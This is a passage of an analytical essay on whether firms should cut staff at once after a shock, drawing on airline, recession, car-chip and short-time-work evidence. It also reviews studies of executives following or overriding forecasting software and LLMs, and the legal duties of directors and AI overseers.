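Southwest could afford to keep its staff. Gittell says it could bear the losses because it had a long-standing policy of keeping money in reserve. Other airlines had spent theirs. AviationPros' *Airlines Now Carrying More Cash* reports that American's parent company bought back $2.56 billion of its own shares between 1997 and 1999. After the attacks, struggling airlines found it hard to borrow. So years before the attacks, their managers had already lost some of their freedom to wait before deciding on layoffs.

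Cash reserves predicted layoffs less well than debt did. Their correlation with layoffs was −0.46, which could be chance. US Airways had the fourth-strongest cash position in the ranking but the most debt. Knowledge at Wharton reports that it lost $2.1 billion in 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in August 2002. Keeping all its staff might have made it go bankrupt sooner.

Gittell argues that the recoveries were slow because layoffs destroy working relationships just when a company needs them. She had measured how well pilots, mechanics, gate agents and other staff coordinated flight departures at nine sites of four airlines. Sites with better coordination got planes away from the gate faster and had fewer complaints and late arrivals. This makes her explanation plausible, but she compared different sites, not the same site before and after a layoff.

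How an airline treated the people it laid off may also have mattered. According to University of Michigan's *Companies in crisis* (2004), Continental paid severance, while US Airways and American broke commitments on severance and benefits, and their employees sued. McGraw Hill's *Southwest Airlines Lays Off Employees for the First Time* (2025) reports that some Southwest employees gave back part of their pay. A planning system that counts only wages and severance would miss the lawsuits and the returned pay.

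The airline study is fairly good evidence that a company with little debt can keep its staff through a severe shock and recover quickly, but much weaker evidence that US Airways would have done better by copying Southwest.

### Companies in three recessions

*Roaring Out of Recession* (Gulati, Nohria and Wohlgezogen, 2010) used a far larger sample of 4,700 listed companies in the recessions of 1980–82, 1990–91 and 2000–02. About 17% did not survive, meaning they went bankrupt, went private or were acquired. A company sold at a good price hasn't failed, so the share that failed was lower.

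Three years after a recession, about 80% of surviving companies had not regained their pre-recession growth rates, and 40% had not regained their pre-recession sales and profits. Only about 9% of companies did better than before the recession and also beat their rivals' growth in sales and profits by at least 10%.

Gulati and colleagues sorted the companies by how they had changed their spending on six items, including staff, production costs, research and equipment. They compared each change with the industry average and counted it only if it fell in the top or bottom third.

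| Group | What it did, compared with rivals | Chance of pulling ahead of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention-focused | Cut at least one item more and raised none | 21% |
| Promotion-focused | Raised at least one item more and cut none | 26% |
| Pragmatic | Cut staff or production costs more, but also spent more on marketing, research or assets | 29% |
| Progressive | Cut production costs more, but not staff, and spent more on both market development and assets | 37% |

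Companies that relied only on cutting staff had an 11% chance. Some progressive companies also cut staff (23%, compared with 56% of the prevention-focused ones).

The percentages in the table count companies that beat their rivals, while the 9% also had to beat their own pre-recession record. Comparing the 37% with the 9% therefore does not show that the progressive strategy quadruples a company's chances. *What Really Prevents Companies from Thriving in a Recession*, a later restatement by Gulati and Wiedman, gives the 9% as a share of surviving companies, whereas the original article gives it as a share of the whole sample.

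The larger difficulty is that weak companies cut more. Gulati and colleagues adjusted for industry averages but not for each company's debt, cash or loss of customers. Suppose strong companies have a 42% chance of pulling ahead after a recession and weak ones 16%, whatever they do. Suppose also that 80% of the companies that mainly cut are weak, and 80% of the companies that mix efficiency with investment are strong. The chance of pulling ahead is then

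- 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 16% = 21% for the companies that mainly cut
- 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 16% = 37% for the companies that mix efficiency with investment

These match the published figures for the prevention-focused and progressive groups, even though strategy has no effect in this example. Strategy may have had an effect in the real recessions, but the percentages can't show whether it did.

The measure of efficiency has a similar weakness. Gulati and colleagues counted a company as more efficient if its production costs fell as a share of sales. But that share also falls when a company raises its prices because customers like its products, so some of the companies counted as more efficient may simply have had popular products.

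More detailed results in the article are less favourable to keeping staff. Among companies that spent more on research and marketing but not on assets, those that cut staff increased their profits by 6.6% a year relative to their industry, against 4.2% for those that improved efficiency instead. Their sales grew more slowly, at 4.6% against 7.1%. Among companies that invested in both markets and assets, profits fell 5.2% a year at those that cut staff and rose 12.2% at those that improved efficiency. The progressive combination did best of the nine, and the top result of nine would usually be somewhat weaker in a new sample.

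The percentages are also of little use for judging survival. A company that invests heavily and goes bankrupt has no growth rate three years later, and the article doesn't compare the failure rates of the four groups. An executive whose company could run out of money needs to know its chance of surviving as much as its chance of becoming a leader.

Sony's cuts looked successful at first. In the recession that began in 2000, the company reduced its workforce by 11%, its research spending by 12% and its capital spending by 23%. Its profit margin rose from 8% in 1999 to 12% in 2002, but its sales growth fell from 11% a year before the recession to 1% afterwards. Anyone judging the cuts by the 2002 margin would have approved of them, and they would have scored well in an optimiser with a two-year horizon. Hewlett-Packard did the opposite, raising research spending by 9% and buying its rival Compaq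 for $25 billion, and then struggled to match the profitability of IBM and Dell. Gulati and colleagues chose both examples knowing how they had turned out, so they illustrate the two risks but don't show how common either is.

### The carmakers' cancelled chips

During the pandemic, many carmakers cancelled their orders for computer chips, a cut that saved little money and took a long time to reverse. Car sales had fallen in early 2020 by as much as 80% in Europe, 70% in China and nearly 50% in the United States, according to McKinsey, and these carmakers expected demand to stay low.

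*The Roadblocks of the COVID-19 Pandemic in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Coffin, Downing and colleagues, 2022) reports that chipmakers then switched to producing for electronics and telecommunications companies, whose demand was rising. Car buyers returned much sooner than expected, and US car production was back at its 2019 level by July 2020. But the chipmakers no longer had enough capacity for the carmakers' orders.

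Getting the capacity back was slow. A chipmaker may need four months to convert a production line back to a chip it used to make, and six months to move production to another site. Switching to a different manufacturer can take a year or more, and a carmaker may need another six to twelve months to approve a new supplier.

A conventional car contained about $330 worth of chips in 2019, while the average new car in the United States sold for more than $45,000 in September 2021. Cancelling the chips for one car therefore saved less than 1% of the car's price.

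S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is* (2023) gives the best estimate of the loss, based on comparing carmakers' announcements with the production it had expected them to plan. It estimates that the industry lost more than 9.5 million vehicles to the chip shortage in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023, or roughly 13 million in all. In September 2021, AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) forecast $210 billion in lost revenue for that year. It assumed only 7.7 million lost vehicles, so the final figure was probably higher.

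The cancellations were only part of the cause. People working from home bought more electronics, which would have strained the supply of chips anyway, and lockdowns in Malaysia made the shortage worse. Carmakers also kept very small stocks of chips.

Carmakers can also lose production without losing profit. Every carmaker was short of chips, so cars became scarce and prices rose. Carmakers put the chips they had into their most profitable models, and S&P Global Mobility notes that some made higher profits on lower volumes. The industry may therefore have lost less from cancelling than the figure of 13 million vehicles suggests, but a carmaker that had kept its supply while its rivals ran short could have sold more cars at the higher prices.

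After the 2011 earthquake and the Fukushima disaster, Toyota required its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, according to The Japan Times (2021), and by March 2021 the chip shortage had hardly affected it. Fortune (2022) reports that Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States in 2021. The stockpile protected Toyota only temporarily, as it had to cut production sharply later that year, and it had tied up money in the stockpile for a decade before needing it. Still, Toyota's managers had learned from the earthquake that chips take a long time to replace, and that was still true in a pandemic none of them had predicted.

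Carmakers could send workers home and call them back later, but they had no similar way to pause a chip order and keep their place in the queue. Employment in the US motor industry fell by more than 450,000, or over 40%, between March and April 2020. Most production workers were on furlough, a temporary leave with little or no pay from the employer, and kept their health benefits. Those at the three Detroit carmakers received 75% of their wages through unemployment benefits and a supplement their union had negotiated. When the plants reopened in May, the carmakers could bring furloughed workers back without recruiting.

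Coffin and colleagues do not indicate that software recommended the cancellations, but a system could easily have made the same mistake. Its forecast of April car sales would have been roughly right, and its purchasing records would have shown a reorder time for chips of three or four months, the usual wait before the pandemic. Only the chipmaker knew how it would use the spare capacity.

### When waiting is the mistake

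Waiting can put a firm with little cash out of business. Carmakers usually pay their parts suppliers 30 to 90 days after the work is done, so in 2020 suppliers had to pay to restart production when almost no money was coming in, and some smaller ones nearly closed.

Few car-parts suppliers failed. Of the 347 companies that blamed their bankruptcy at least partly on the pandemic, only eight were car-parts suppliers. Coffin and colleagues attribute the suppliers' survival partly to government programmes and partly to help from larger companies. The parts maker Delphi, for example, helped two of its own suppliers by buying raw materials for them or paying them early. If a supplier had closed in April because it forecast that it would run out of cash, its forecast would have left out this help, which nobody could have counted on in March.

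Continental faced a similar problem in 2001. Analysts expected it to be one of the first airlines to run out of cash, and it announced its 12,000 job cuts about a week before Congress approved a $15 billion rescue for the industry. Whether the cuts were right depends partly on whether Continental's managers should have expected the rescue.

Governments can also pay companies to keep their staff. Under short-time work, a firm reduces employees' hours and the state covers part of the lost wages. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) reports that 15% of employees in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France were on such schemes in April 2020.

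Giupponi and Landais measured the effects of short-time work using Italian social security records from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Italy's rules let some firms into the scheme and kept others out, so the two groups could be compared. This design is stronger than those of the airline and recession studies because the rules, and not only the firms' own condition, determined which firms received support. Firms that used the scheme cut hours sharply but kept many more people employed.

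The benefit of subsidized short-time work depends on how long the shock lasts. If the slump is short, the firm still has its trained staff when customers return. In a long slump, the subsidy can keep people in firms with little future, and their jobs may disappear when it ends. Bocconi University, where Giupponi works, says short-time work can then also stop people from moving to healthier firms and hold back economic growth. Giupponi and Landais suggest making firms pay part of the cost, so that those expecting to recover are more likely to apply.

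However, these costs fall mostly on the wider economy, and an executive decides for one firm. If a weak firm keeps people whom a healthier rival could employ better, the rival bears much of the loss. A subsidy makes waiting cheaper for the firm. If the state paid half the wages of the 300 people in the layoff example for six months, cutting at once would be better than waiting only if the chance of a long slump were at least 85%, instead of 69%.

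Such support makes the pandemic a difficult test of whether keeping staff pays. A firm that kept its staff and recovered may have made a good decision, or may have received more public money than a firm that cut. US airlines accepted government money in 2020 and also offered buyouts to their most expensive employees. According to the trade analysts at AirInsight, the buyouts later hurt many of them when they had to rebuild their workforces. Its employment figures show the airline job market improving from November 2020, well before the pandemic ended. This is evidence that the airlines found staff hard to replace, but the buyouts may still have been sensible for an airline that couldn't know in April how long it would need to survive.

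In one week of April 2020, Southwest's traffic was down 97% on the year before and the airline burned through $200 million. Its chief executive, Gary Kelly, told Fortune (2021) that he couldn't tell whether the fall would be brief or long. Southwest, known for keeping its staff through sudden shocks, again avoided layoffs. It made its first in February 2025, when it dismissed 1,750 people, about 15% of its corporate staff, because of high costs and weak profits that looked lasting.

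### The facts that decide it

Four facts do most to determine whether a firm should cut at once, and AI systems hold them very unevenly.

| | Cutting at once makes more sense if | What a planning system normally holds | What an LLM can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and debt | The firm can't pay its staff until it learns more | Bank balance, debts and monthly costs | Very little, unless someone uploads the accounts |
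| Length of the slump | It will be long | An estimate based on past slumps | Possible outcomes, but no reliable date |
| Cost of rebuilding | People and supplies are easy to replace | Severance and perhaps recruitment costs | Examples from other firms |
| Public support | None is likely to arrive in time | Nothing, unless someone enters it | Announced schemes, if it can search for them |

A planning system has better data on cash than on anything else, but those figures can still mislead. They show what the firm has and owes, while its survival may depend on whether a bank will lend it more next month, which after September 2001 a firm had to ask its bank to find out.

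Nobody knows in advance how long a slump will last, but a firm can often find out more about what it would take to rebuild, because some of that information is available from outside sources such as suppliers. In March 2020, a carmaker could have asked its chip supplier how long it would take to restore a cancelled order, and could have used the answer without forecasting car sales.

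## What executives add when they follow or overrule a machine

A finance chief whose planning system recommends dismissing 300 people may learn something the system doesn't know by calling a customer or supplier. But her decision to follow or overrule the system improves only if she uses that knowledge well. Researchers have tested how well people do this in studies of executives, consultants, and staff who adjust their companies' forecasts and prices. None of these studies is about layoffs. The study closest to an investment decision asked consultants which of a company's brands had the most room to grow.

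### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Everyone saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to discuss the share with a small group of peers or to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast.

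In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the forecasts of those who had talked to peers had become more accurate.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers took decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but this is an indirect measure, because ChatGPT may have given people a figure with decimals to copy. Asking for a range, as Ben-David and colleagues did with finance chiefs, would have been a better test.

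The accuracy result depends on Nvidia's share price on a single day. Both groups started from similar forecasts, and their averages ended up about $7 apart. If the price had finished more than about $1.50 above the average first forecast, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer, and Nvidia's shares can easily move that much in a day.

The shift towards optimism is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. It also fits how LLMs forecast share prices on their own. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that LLM forecasts extend recent trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow.

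Nvidia's price had been rising, so extending the trend made the executives more hopeful. After a shock, sales are falling, so extending the trend could make an LLM's advice too pessimistic and push an executive towards layoffs. The general optimism of the LLM's advice would work against this, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining ChatGPT with a discussion, which is sensible, but no group in the experiment did this.

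### Consultants who had the facts in front of them

A 2023 experiment found that people may follow an LLM even when they have information that contradicts it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group advised a fictional chief executive on which brand to develop. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the answer, and the researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would miss those details without guidance.

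| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training in how to use it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their advice scored higher for coherence. A chief executive who judged the advice by how well it read would have trusted the less accurate groups more. The GPT-4 group that received training did worse than the one that didn't, but the gap could be chance, so the training may not have done any harm.

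Because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment doesn't show how often an LLM misleads people. Other consultants in the study did better with GPT-4 on 18 product-development tasks that suited it. Current models would probably find the details in the notes, which would make the percentages out of date. But people may well still be willing, as these consultants were, to rely on a good-looking answer instead of rereading the interviews.

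People can also follow a machine too little. In a fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI.

### When planners change a sales forecast

Companies have let staff overrule forecasting software for decades, so there is far more evidence on overrides than on executives who consult LLMs. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. In each company, software forecast a product's sales, and planners could then change the forecast to account for information the software lacked, such as a promotion.

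Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecasts less accurate. Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than planners who raised one.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The table shows the size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after planners changed the forecasts. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of errors.

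| | Median error, software | Median error, after change | Average error, software | Average error, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average rose, so a minority of very bad changes outweighed many modest improvements. At the retailer, raising a forecast roughly doubled both the median and the average error.

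The error measure exaggerates this difference somewhat. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% of actual sales but too high by any amount, so a mistaken increase counts more heavily than a mistaken reduction. But the planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast. At the retailer, 51% of increases went the wrong way, compared with 21% of reductions. For the manufacturers, the figures were 34% and 28%.

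The size of a change seems to reflect how good the planner's information was. Among the manufacturers' increases, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. At the retailer, small increases were right only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a supermarket has ordered a promotion, and small ones when they merely feel that the figure looks low. These small changes resemble the false exceptions that Meehl and his colleagues warned about.

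Later research broadly agrees. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) examined six datasets and found that only about half of the changed forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the originals. Reductions again did better than increases. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners sometimes change a forecast just because the previous one was badly wrong. *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems* reports on a drug company that researchers followed for fifteen years. Managers there believed they made extensive use of their forecasting software, but they overrode most of its forecasts, often making them less accurate.

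These findings give slight reason to doubt the head of sales in the layoff example. His phone calls suggest that demand will recover sooner than the system predicts, and acting on them means raising a sales forecast, the kind of change planners handled worst. But his change is also large and based on specific facts, and the manufacturers' large increases were mostly in the right direction. Apart from being in the wrong direction, their most common fault was being too large.

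If he is right to lower the probability of a long slump but has lowered it twice as much as he should, it should fall from 60% to 42.5%, not 25%. Cutting now would then still be worth more than keeping everyone, but only by about $2 million, and waiting would be better than either.

The planners' forecasts covered single products one week or one month ahead, in ordinary times. A shock could change which overrides help. In April 2020, forecasts from a model fitted to earlier sales would have been too high for hotels, so almost any reduction would have improved them. A year later, the same model's forecasts might have been too low, and planners would have needed to raise them. There seems to be no published study of whether companies' overrides during the pandemic made their forecasts better or worse.

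### What overrides do to profit

A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn a company more money. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly at a car parts retailer. Overall, merchants made decisions significantly less profitable when they overrode the company's decision software. They did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products.

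A likely explanation is that the software has years of data on a mature product but little on a growing one, while merchants hear from garages and suppliers why the growing one is selling. A shock should therefore favor the merchants, because it makes much of the old data irrelevant, but after an unprecedented event they may lack information too.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a newer experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone. These merchants changed the algorithm's inputs and let it choose the action, whereas Kesavan and Kushwaha's merchants overrode the software's decisions.

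An executive could likewise enter 25% as the probability of a long slump and rerun the layoff system, instead of crossing out its recommendation to "dismiss 300 people". The system would still weigh severance, rehiring and lost sales consistently. But the two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the products or the quality of the software, so they don't prove that changing the inputs is better than overruling the output.

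The online fashion shop Zalando tested whether software can distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Algorithms set most of its prices, and managers can lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes managers who follow fashion trends closely but have to set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

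For each override, Zalando's software predicted how much the manager's price would raise or lower the profit margin. In an experiment with 32,000 products, the researchers blocked only the overrides that the software rated poorly, and profit rose. In another experiment, with 650,000 products, they blocked all overrides in the test group. Revenue fell, and profit didn't change significantly. The overrides that the software had rated highly did increase profit.

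So the managers had useful knowledge but also made avoidable mistakes, and a filter could partly separate the two. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, though the company had no obvious reason to prefer either answer.

A filter of this kind would be risky after a shock, because the software would evaluate each override using forecasts that the shock may have made unreliable. If a manager had cut the price of suits in March 2020 because offices were closing, a system whose forecasts still assumed a normal spring could have rated the cut as a serious mistake. Zalando could also test its filter on hundreds of thousands of products, while a firm that dismisses 300 people once has no comparable set of decisions to test one on.

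### Using private information only where it applies

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong investigated why people with useful knowledge often use it badly. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. For some products, they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they had extra information.

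Suppose a system predicts that two hotels will each buy 100 hours of support. The finance chief knows that one of them has burned down and will buy none. She has no extra information about the other, but her own guess is 60 hours. If she always goes halfway between the system's figure and her own, she predicts 50 hours for the burned hotel and 80 for the other. She should have predicted 0 for the first, because she knew about the fire, and kept the system's 100 for the second, because she knew nothing that justified changing it.

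This habit of averaging increased the participants' prediction errors by 20–61%. Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, let them see which of their own facts were new and reduced their errors by 25%. Steering them away from averaging, and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, reduced errors by 34%.

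Companies usually ask an expert for a complete forecast and feed it into the algorithm. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) instead asked each person how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for information that only that person had.

Asking the finance chief only for an adjustment helps because it leaves out work that people do inconsistently. To make a complete forecast, she has to weigh public data such as past sales and infection figures again, then add what customers told her by phone. Suppose her typical random error is 12% in weighing the public data and 5% in judging the phone calls. If the two errors are independent, her complete forecast has a typical error of 13% (√(12² + 5²)), compared with 5% for the adjustment alone. The company could reduce the larger error by giving her complete forecast less weight, but it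 would also lose part of what she learned from the calls.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions whenever people make random errors of this kind, but has no advantage for someone perfectly consistent. Their experiments with students and paid online workers supported the theory. Executives may behave differently, but the surveys by Ben-David and colleagues give little reason to expect them to be more careful.

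After a shock, the finance chief could use this method by asking what she has learned that isn't in the system's data, and how far that alone should move its 60%. But the method leaves the public data to the algorithm, and if the closed borders have changed what those data mean, even a perfect adjustment for the phone calls will start from the wrong figure. So she also has to judge the model itself, as well as her customers, by asking whether 60% is a reasonable starting point.

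### Who answers for the decision

Company law generally holds directors responsible for a decision to cut staff, whatever advice they used. In Delaware, where most large American listed companies are registered, courts seldom punish directors for a business decision that turned out badly if they acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, even though the price was well above the market price.

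Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It describes those experts as persons, so it is unclear whether the protection covers directors who rely directly on an AI. They are probably safer if the finance chief presents the recommendation, explains what it leaves out and answers questions. A board that approved 300 dismissals because a chatbot recommended them, without asking what data it had, would look more like the board in *Van Gorkom*, which the court found grossly negligent for approving a merger without informing itself adequately.

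The Companies Act 2006 requires British directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and to consider the long-term consequences of a decision and the interests of employees. An optimiser that maximises cash after six months accounts for neither long-term consequences nor employees' interests, so directors who simply adopted its recommendation could have trouble showing that they had considered these factors.

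The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended for decisions about ending employment as high-risk. Companies that use such systems will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee them, and tell affected workers and their representatives beforehand. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and the system's design should help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

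A tool that ranks employees for dismissal clearly falls within this category. A planning system that only recommends cutting 300 jobs is a less certain case because it doesn't assess individuals. A general-purpose chatbot is also an uncertain case because classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose. A company that adapts one to choose whom to dismiss may take on a provider's duties as well as a user's.

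EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Dismissals chosen by an AI may therefore count as solely automated even if a manager signs every list. The rule protects individuals, so it applies more to who loses a job than to how many jobs a company cuts.

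### Review by someone who knows nothing extra

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but it doesn't require them to have information the system lacks. If a reviewer has the same information as the system and no better way of interpreting it, she can't improve its predictions except by luck. If the system is right 80% of the time and she reverses one in ten of its recommendations at random, the decisions will be right only 74% of the time. If she never reverses any, accuracy stays at 80% and her review only adds delay.

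A reviewer can be useful even without private information about demand. She can check whether the system used this month's bank balance, whether the law allows the dismissals, and whether the objective includes the cost of rehiring. These checks don't require her to guess how long the slump will last, which she can't predict better than the system.

Before changing the probability, she could also write down which fact justifies the change and whether the system already has it. If she can only write "the cut feels premature", the evidence from forecasting suggests leaving the probability alone.

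A company can't judge an executive from one layoff decision, but it could record her changes to monthly sales forecasts in ordinary times and check whether the large ones made the forecasts more accurate. The record would at least show whether she changes forecasts for good reasons, although someone who is reliable about next month's orders may still be wrong about when borders will reopen.
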